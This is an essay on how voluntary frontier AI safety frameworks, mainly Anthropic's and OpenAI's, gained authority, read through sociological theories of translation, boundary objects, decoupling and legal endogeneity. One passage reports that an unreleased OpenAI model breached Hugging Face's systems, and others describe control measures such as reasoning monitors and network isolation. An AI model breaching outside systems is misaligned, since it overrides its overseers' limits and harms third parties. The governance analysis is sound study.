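# How voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks gain authority and enrol other actors

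## What frontier safety frameworks are and who uses them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out when one of its most capable models would be too dangerous to train or release, and what the company would then do. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and much less with everyday faults such as wrong answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first example that September and called it a responsible scaling policy (RSP). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and the start-up Magic has an AGI Readiness Policy.

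No law required these frameworks in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, the company documents also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California can hold a company to its framework, but the company still decides much of what the framework contains and can revise it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The same day, a defender of the change pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

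### From a test result to a decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that recur across the frameworks, which can be grouped into five parts. The risk domains are the kinds of catastrophe a developer watches for, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Within each domain, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards. Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test understates the danger. Safeguards include filters and access limits to prevent misuse by customers, and security for the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run the model without filters. Governance covers who reviews the evidence, who makes decisions, who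 oversees the decision-makers, and how the company may change the framework.

A threshold and its safeguards together make an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. OpenAI publicly applied one such commitment in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical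 if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

In early August 2026, internal tests of an unreleased model, Astra, showed a large advance in coding and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It had not yet established that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it treated the doubt as reason enough to act. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, strengthened protection of the weights and set up monitors to read Astra's written reasoning for signs of risky action. It also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and said it would work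 with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added further measures, which were also a response to an incident before the 7 August announcement. In that incident, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, since its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly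 strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work, and both go to an internal Safety Advisory Group before deployment. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the release. The framework affected what OpenAI's engineers could do in August, since some of their work stopped. It is harder to tell whether it could have stopped the release, because OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when version 2 appeared, anticipated this problem. It complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance,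 so the document was not much of a commitment, and that OpenAI had yet to specify how it would respond to Critical thresholds.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy applied the same logic through a series of ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the four biosafety levels of American laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more hazardous organisms. At biosafety level 1, staff work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers agents such as the Ebola virus, they wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets in an isolated part of the building.

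Anthropic applied this approach to AI models by defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but offer little that a search engine would not. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. It promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

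Later versions separated capability thresholds from safeguards. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL Standards are sets of technical and operational measures, and capability thresholds determine which set applies. One threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that crosses it needs ASL-3 protection.

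The comparison with biosafety makes AI safety levels look somewhat better founded than they are. Microbiologists know most pathogens from a long record of infections, and two US government agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, publish the guidance on how to contain them. A new AI model has no such record, so people can discover its abilities only through testing and use. The developer that hopes to sell the model also defines the levels and decides which one applies.

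Anthropic has since moved away from levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with three columns: a threshold, what Anthropic plans to do about it, and what the whole industry ought to do. For models that could give people with basic training help with weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. "ASL-3" is now mainly a name for these existing protections, which include classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. In the industry column, the recommendation is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests and safeguards would be enough, and that it cannot commit to following the industry column if it acts alone.

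### Publication, 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, which it described as a living document. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit, which the South Korean and British governments hosted.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The commitments had no legal force, but a company that signed and then published nothing would be breaking a promise made in front of governments, rather than just not following a practice of a few rivals.

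METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, compared with those twenty promises. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine belong to American companies and none to a Chinese developer. Of the other three companies, Naver is South Korean, G42 is Emirati and Cohere is Canadian.

Companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's count still listed Anthropic's at version 2.2. On its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as current, in effect since 8 July. It is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and had begun to replace it by August 2026. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 in December 2025.

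### Who uses the documents

Developers use their frameworks to make release decisions, as OpenAI did with Astra, and to influence one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story, but competition for staff is at least a plausible way for a voluntary document to spread.

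A developer may do more for safety than its framework requires. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where its policy did not require it. According to Eadicicco (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

Third-party evaluators, bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, use a framework as a standard for their assessments. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could state this disagreement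 so precisely only because Anthropic had committed to a threshold in writing.

Investors are now among the readers of these frameworks. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had determined that its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress had been met. The policy defines this as progress at double the usual rate, with the automation of research plausibly a substantial cause. In its worked example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency of algorithms, a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card (the safety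 report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy's definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. They also show that applying a threshold that looks numerical can require a lot of judgment.

Legislators have adopted the form of these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define risk tiers in terms of what models can do. Regulators need a text they can hold a company to, and increasingly this is a separate document from the company's original framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices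 align with the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Anthropic also addresses legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

Some critics use the frameworks to hold companies to their earlier commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examines how far Anthropic broke promises when it rewrote its policy, and whether it had benefited from people who relied on them. Other critics object to the frameworks themselves. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that a framework measures a model against limits set by its developer, not against a level of risk that society has accepted. A company could then comply fully with its framework while the wider system of models, users and tools stayed unsafe. Singhal argues that a law making such frameworks compulsory would entrench the problem, though he grants that the safeguards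 can still lower real risks.

All these groups now argue in terms that a few companies and one evaluator introduced. This raises the question of how the frameworks gained authority, meaning that others treat them as the reference for what should be done, whether or not a law compels them. A second question is whose interests shaped the documents, since developers chose the risks, the thresholds and the people who decide. A third is why the texts are similar. Companies may have reached a consensus about what makes a model safe enough, for reasons each party could defend, which would be reassuring. They may also have copied Anthropic, followed METR's advice, or filled in the headings that governments asked for.

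## What research on other standards says about how rules gain authority

Since the 1970s sociologists have studied how people come to treat a rule as authoritative when no law makes them follow it. Four bodies of this work are relevant to frontier safety frameworks, though their cases come from outside AI. The cases are a scallop project in Brittany, a natural history museum in California, the environmental code of the American chemical industry, and the grievance procedures of American employers. The four bodies of work lead to different expectations about whose interests a standard serves, whether the people who share it agree, and whether it changes what people do.

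### Scallops and fishermen in St Brieuc Bay

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three French marine researchers from a 1972 meeting in Brest, Brittany, to explain how a few people acquire the right to speak for many others. By the early 1970s, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost emptied the scallop grounds at Brest, and catches in St Brieuc Bay were falling too. The three researchers had seen Japanese growers shelter scallop larvae in the sea until they were large enough to sow on the seabed. At the meeting, scientists and fishermen's representatives discussed whether controlled cultivation could raise production in France.

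Michel Callon uses the term "translation" for the process in which one actor defines a problem in a way that leads others to accept roles in solving it. He divides the process into four steps, which overlap in practice.

The researchers first defined the problem as whether the local species, *Pecten maximus*, anchors itself to a support as a larva, as its Japanese relative does. Nobody knew, because fishermen had only seen adult scallops in their dredges and biologists had paid the subject little attention. In their reports, the three researchers also explained why the answer mattered to everyone else. They wrote that the fishermen were ruining their own livelihood but cared about their long-term income, that other biologists wanted to fill a gap in knowledge, and that the scallops would dwindle without protection. These descriptions were the researchers' own. If the others accepted them,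 the research programme became what Callon calls an obligatory passage point, a person, test or document that all the others must go through to reach their own aims.

The researchers' next step was to lock the others in, which Callon calls *interessement*, from the Latin for "to be between". They put something between each ally and whatever might draw it away. For the larvae, this was a physical barrier of fine-netted bags, hung in lines, that kept out starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, the researchers held a series of meetings where they presented graphs of the falling stock and reports of the Japanese harvests. For fellow scientists, they wrote papers and gave conference talks.

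Enrolment is the step at which the others take up the roles offered to them, and here it took much bargaining and adjustment. Larvae anchored best in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest. Collectors made of straw or broom stopped the water from circulating. The number of anchored larvae never reached Japanese levels, so the researchers had to persuade their colleagues that it was high enough to show that the species anchors at all. The colleagues agreed on condition that the researchers acknowledge earlier work that had predicted this. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

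Finally, the three researchers spoke for the other groups. About a hundred larvae had come to represent all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates represented the fishermen, and a few conference-goers represented the scientific community. In a lecture theatre in Brest in November 1974, the researchers could use tables and curves to state what all three groups were and wanted.

The collectors worked for one season but came up empty in later years. The scallops from that season were growing in a protected area behind a concrete belt until a crowd of fishermen dredged them up one Christmas Eve. The fishermen's delegates had accepted a long-term plan on their behalf, but the fishermen had never agreed to wait. The researchers' colleagues and funders grew sceptical. Callon's account ends with the researchers altering their equipment and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

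Callon deliberately uses the same vocabulary for shellfish and people, and writes of "negotiating" with larvae. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected, in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992), that only marine biologists can tell us what scallops do, so a sociologist who writes this way ends up deferring to the experts he meant to study. A more practical difficulty in applying the theory is that its vocabulary fits success and failure equally well, and Callon presents his account as no more valid than any other. To test the theory usefully, a researcher therefore has to specify in advance what would not fit it.

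If frontier safety frameworks gained authority through translation, the record should show that one actor, or a small group, framed the question of when a model is too dangerous to release so that its own kind of test could answer it. That group should have described roles for rival developers, evaluators and governments before any of them asked for one. The others should find it hard to pursue their own aims without going through a framework or a capability test. Some should defect when the short-term gain is large, especially where a few representatives consented on behalf of many. It would count against the theory if several developers had arrived at similar documents independently, or if regulators and evaluators could do the same work just as well without a framework.

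### A zoology museum in Berkeley

In Callon's account, everything narrows to the question that three researchers asked. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, compared this to a funnel and thought it misleading as a general picture. They argued that in most joint work, several parties try to enrol one another at the same time, and without coercion, each can keep the others as allies only by leaving their interests intact. Their case was the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939.

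Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She paid for the building and the salaries, and approved the museum's expenses in minute detail. She wanted a record of Californian wildlife before development destroyed it, and cared little for theory. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection. He therefore needed specimens from the same places over decades, with exact notes on where and when each animal had lived. Amateur naturalists liked collecting and hoped to help conservation. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to get them to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. The university's administrators judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in.

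These people did not agree on what the museum was for, and Star and Griesemer's central claim is that such agreement was unnecessary. "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation," they write, and they regard this as a basic finding about all kinds of work. They attribute the museum's success to two things.

One was a set of standardised methods. Grinnell told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, to record the altitude and county of capture, and to write full notes even when the information seemed trivial. The instructions covered how to collect but not why, so amateurs could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, and people with different beliefs about evolution could follow them equally well. Grinnell also had to limit the demands he made, because collectors were already camping in the wilderness, catching elusive animals and bargaining with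 farmers, and too many rules would have driven them off. Star and Griesemer therefore read each protocol as the record of a compromise.

The other was a supply of boundary objects. A boundary object is a thing that groups with different aims can all use, because it is loose in common use and precise in each group's own use. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum and warned that the list was not exhaustive:

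- Repositories are indexed collections, such as a library or the museum itself, from which people can take what they need without first settling what the collection is for.
- An ideal type is a description vague enough to suit everyone, such as the concept of a species, which matches no single specimen exactly.
- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents. Amateurs and biologists both drew maps of California with the same borders, but the amateurs filled theirs with trails and campsites and the biologists filled theirs with ecological "life zones".
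- Standardised forms, such as the sheet a collector completed for each animal, carry the same information unchanged from one place to another.

The museum was an easy case for cooperation because most of the participants wanted to preserve Californian nature, and the museum could pay those who did not. The surviving archives also contain more about the managers, so Grinnell and Alexander appear in much more detail than the trappers, as Star and Griesemer admit. In a note, they thank a referee for pointing out the limits of a model based on cooperation and the importance of conflict and authority in science. These limits matter because groups that share a widely used object may have very unequal power over its contents.

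The concept became so popular that researchers began to find boundary objects everywhere. Star set out its limits in *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), also published in French as *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010). She complained that most users of the term had kept only one of its three parts, the idea that different groups can interpret the same thing differently. A national flag would meet that test, and so would almost anything else. The other two parts are that the groups must be doing some work together, which determines the form the object needs to take, and that they must move back and forth between the loose shared version and precise local ones. The concept also does not apply at every scale.

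Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, pointed out that the usual examples of boundary objects, such as forms and maps, already have an agreed structure, so they don't show how people manage before one exists. Star argued that boundary objects can later grow into standards and then into infrastructure, which people stop noticing until it fails. People whose concerns do not fit the standard may then start building something else.

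For frameworks, this means developers, evaluators, legislators and investors should be able to use the same document while disagreeing about how dangerous the models are. The shared text should stay loose where the groups disagree, for instance on how much risk is acceptable, while each group keeps a stricter version for its own work, such as a test protocol or a legal definition. Developers who cannot agree on a level of risk might still agree on how to report it, as Grinnell's collectors agreed on labels.

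This could turn out wrong in several ways. If everyone reads the text the same way, it is an ordinary standard that rests on consensus. If one group's reading binds all the others, Callon's funnel is the better description. If the groups cite the text but do no work with it, it is just vague.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The collectors Star and Griesemer studied could see whether a specimen had a label. But outsiders often cannot see whether an organisation follows its own rules, and sociologists of organisations have focused on these cases.

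John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. Having the expected offices, plans and procedures brings legitimacy, which brings money and protection from criticism. But these structures often get in the way of the work or conflict with one another. Organisations respond by decoupling, or leaving a gap between the formal policy they display and what they do. A favourite example was schools, which classify pupils and certify teachers with great care but rarely inspect what happens in the classroom. Managers keep their goals vague, avoid close evaluation and trust that people are acting in good faith. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan thought that it often let competent people get on with their jobs.

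In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They called the process isomorphism and identified three sources of it. The first is compulsion by governments and by other organisations on which one depends, as when factories install pollution controls to satisfy a regulator. The second is imitation. When managers do not know what works, they copy an organisation that seems successful, much as Japan's reformers in the late nineteenth century modelled their navy on Britain's and their courts on France's. The third is shared professions, because people who have the same training, move between employers and meet at the same conferences tend to see the same solutions as obvious. DiMaggio and Powell stressed that all three can operate without any evidence that the organisations perform better as a result.

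Pressure to be like its peers might change a company's conduct, or only its paperwork. Which of these happens matters a great deal for voluntary safety rules, and the American chemical industry provided a test.

Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes arose only in industries that citizens and government saw as out of control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was seen this way after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the industry's American trade association started its Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to this kind of public distrust. Every member had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency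 response. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that fell short, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry self-regulation without sanctions*, tested whether members of the association improved their environmental performance faster than non-members once the programme began. Proponents of self-regulation expected the programme to make environmental improvement a normal part of business, even without penalties. Critics expected companies to benefit from the programme's reputation without making the effort. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered some 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, both members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by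 toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform, even in a powerful industry association, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

This study's conclusion depends largely on its comparison with non-members. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that Lenox thought the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who had looked only at members, before and after 1989, would have seen emissions fall and could easily have credited Responsible Care.

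Because companies choose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members from the start. Lenox discusses this as adverse selection, where the firms with the worst records have the most to gain from a good label. He distinguishes it from moral hazard, where members relax once they have the label, and from free riding, where companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Cunningham (1994) had already identified such collective action problems in *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study of the programme.

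Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for self-selection in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, which strengthens the original result. But in a companion paper on industrial accidents, they found that membership reduced accidents by around two thirds. A likely explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, decoupling can affect one part of a code but not another, depending on who bears the harm.

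According to The Duke Chronicle, the industry defended itself in 2002 by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. This defence concerned the programme's future and did not answer the finding about its first decade. But it suggests that the association had come to see self-assessment as a weakness.

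After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the operators of American nuclear power stations set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year and made inspection part of it from the start. All of them joined, though no statute required it. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that included experienced staff from other companies' plants spent about two weeks at a site, watched people work and graded the plant. INPO's president presented the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was in the room when his peers learned about it. The operators' mutual insurer required membership and later tied its premiums to the grades.

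Rees's account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little in response. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility that its recovery plan failed to address the real problem, corporate management, and the company's two top executives left within months. INPO could help remove a chief executive, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. Rees regarded the regulator as essential to INPO's power, because companies listened to INPO partly to keep the government away.

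The INPO case is weaker evidence than the chemical studies in one respect. Every operator belonged, so Rees had no non-members to compare with members, and the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. INPO also worked under unusual conditions. Most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, which made it easy to share safety information. They also believed that one more serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. INPO kept its grades from the public, which made managers more candid but prevented outsiders from checking the grades.

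Bromley and Powell pointed out in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that an organisation can also carry out its policy faithfully and still fail to achieve the policy's purpose, because the link between the two was only an assumption. An inspector who checks only for compliance will not detect this failure.

DiMaggio and Powell's reasoning suggests that frameworks will grow alike even if nobody knows whether they work, because their goals are ambiguous and their methods uncertain. Each possible cause of this similarity should produce different evidence. If governments compelled it, the texts should change after an official demand and follow its headings. If companies imitated a leader, they should reproduce its accidental features along with its good ideas. If shared professions are responsible, the same staff, advisers and evaluators should have worked on several texts.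 Lasting differences between companies under similar pressure would count against the theory, as would similar provisions that each company had justified from its own evidence.

The gap between what a framework promises and what the developer does, known as decoupling, should be widest where no outsider inspects, where compliance costs the most and where others would suffer the harm. If so, a developer would keep its promises to protect its model weights, which are its own property, more reliably than its promises to delay a release. The strongest evidence against this would be a developer that repeatedly accepted large commercial losses because of its framework, in a way outsiders could verify.

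### Grievance procedures in American employment law

Regulators had a background role in both industrial cases, and their standards were largely independent of the industry's own. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when that independence weakens. She used the term "legal endogeneity" to describe how law takes its content from the practices of the organisations it governs.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without defining it in detail or specifying how employers should comply. Companies needed to show they were complying, so personnel managers and lawyers created anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced how the grievance procedure spread. Personnel specialists promoted it as protection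 against lawsuits before the courts had given them much reason to think it was. The procedures also resembled those of courts, with complaints, hearings and appeals, which made them seem fair to judges. Private rule-makers still borrow legal forms. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, observes this in social media companies' appeals systems.

Companies had adopted grievance procedures as a guess about what the law required, and the courts then made them part of the law. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an employer's grievance procedure was relevant to whether the employer was liable for sexual harassment by a supervisor, but that having one did not settle the question. In 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* gave employers a defence if the harassment had not led to a dismissal, demotion or similar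 action. The employer had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

A few Supreme Court cases might be exceptions, so Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, examined how ordinary federal judges reasoned. They sampled about a thousand employment discrimination opinions from district and appeals courts, covering 1965 to 1999. They coded each opinion for three increasingly strong responses to structures such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. A judge might merely refer to the structure, treat it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or defer to it by inferring from its existence that the employer had behaved fairly, without asking whether it worked.

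All three became more common over the period. Deference was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required a judge to decide something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's intent. The second condition makes sense because a judge who cannot see intent will look for a substitute, and a written procedure is easy to see.

This evidence is limited because most disputes never reach a written opinion, and the cases that do may be unusual. Deference is also harmless if the structures do prevent discrimination. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly offer some evidence on this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), a study of 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making particular people or committees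 responsible for results did much more. Judges who treat all such structures as signs of fairness will therefore sometimes be right, but they need to examine how each structure works to know when.

In Edelman's theory, companies can shape what a law requires without lobbying, writing the law, or even agreeing on what they want from it. It is enough that the legislature leaves a term vague, professionals offer a visible way to comply, and officials later find it convenient to recognise this as compliance.

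The theory implies that vague duties to manage catastrophic risk will take their meaning from what leading developers already do. It predicts that references to company practice will come first, and that regulators or courts will later accept the existence of a framework as evidence of reasonable care. They would do so most readily where the model's abilities are hard to observe and the people at risk are not represented. A law that borrowed the form of a framework would be only an early sign of this process. It would count against the theory if officials set their own limits on risk, tested whether safeguards worked and penalised companies whose frameworks were well presented but ineffective.

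### Telling the theories apart

Similar frameworks are consistent with all of these theories, so the similarity doesn't show which one applies. More than one theory can also apply to the same case. Grinnell controlled a passage point and supplied boundary objects in the same museum, and the employers whose procedures impressed the courts may well have decoupled those procedures from daily practice. To tell which process was at work at a given stage, researchers need to know who acted first, how each group used the text, what companies did when compliance was expensive, and what officials accepted as proof.

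| Theory | What to expect of frameworks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One group defines the problem and the roles; others must pass through its tests or documents; some defect when it pays | Independent invention; others reach their aims as easily without a framework |
| Boundary objects | Groups cooperate through a loose shared text and stricter versions of their own, without agreeing on safety | One shared reading; one group's reading binds everyone; no joint work |
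| Decoupling | Conduct falls short of the text, most of all where no outsider inspects and outsiders bear the harm | Verified compliance at a large commercial cost |
| Isomorphism | Texts grow alike through compulsion, imitation or shared professions, with or without better results | Lasting differences under similar pressure; likeness that each company justified from its own evidence |
| Legal endogeneity | Law takes its content from company practice; officials come to accept a framework as proof of care | Officials set their own limits and test whether safeguards work |

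## What the authors of the first frameworks set out to do

If Callon's theory applies, the people who gave the frameworks authority should have described roles for everyone else in advance. In September and October 2023, when only Anthropic had published a policy, they explained what they hoped would follow. In February 2026, as Anthropic rewrote that policy, they explained what they had been trying to do. The 2023 texts are better evidence of their intentions because the writers could not yet know which hopes would fail, though they were also trying to win support.

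Nearly all the people who developed the first frameworks had a stake in the outcome. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage. Evan Hubinger, whose *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) gave the most detailed account of how the plan might succeed, was an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy. METR tests models, so a rule that depends on test results makes its work more important.

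### METR's proposal of September 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect. The public therefore saw an example before the general definition, although METR had already been consulting with several parties about such policies. Under METR's definition, a developer would have to delay deployment or further development whenever its current protective measures were inadequate for the danger its model posed.

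METR thought a good policy should have five components. Limits, protections and evaluation correspond to the thresholds, safeguards and tests of later frameworks. Response is what the developer will do if a model passes a limit before the safeguards are ready, including whether it is prepared to pause. Accountability covers how outsiders can check the other four components, and how the developer can change the policy without haste or secrecy.

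In METR's example, a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would then have to keep users from getting this help and thieves from getting the weights. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not fully protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as possible and develop no more models with that ability until its security improved. For some abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought a policy might have to commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

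The proposal was meant to appeal to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development as well as those who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept the same conditional promise because their disagreement was about when the condition would be met. METR noted in parentheses that this worked only if the tests were accurate enough.

METR also wrote that it hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It hoped third parties would compare and criticise the policies while the developers learned from following them. Regulators could later draw on these practices and hire the people who had carried them out. This matches the theory's prediction that roles come first, but only weakly supports it, because almost anyone promoting a new standard would write something similar.

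METR warns on its page that voluntary commitments will not contain the risks adequately and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation. In a footnote, METR explains that it edited this paragraph on 26 October 2023 after readers worried that people would think it presented RSPs as a good replacement for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one.

METR foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that its rivals posed an unacceptably high risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

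### If-then commitments and the trouble with tests

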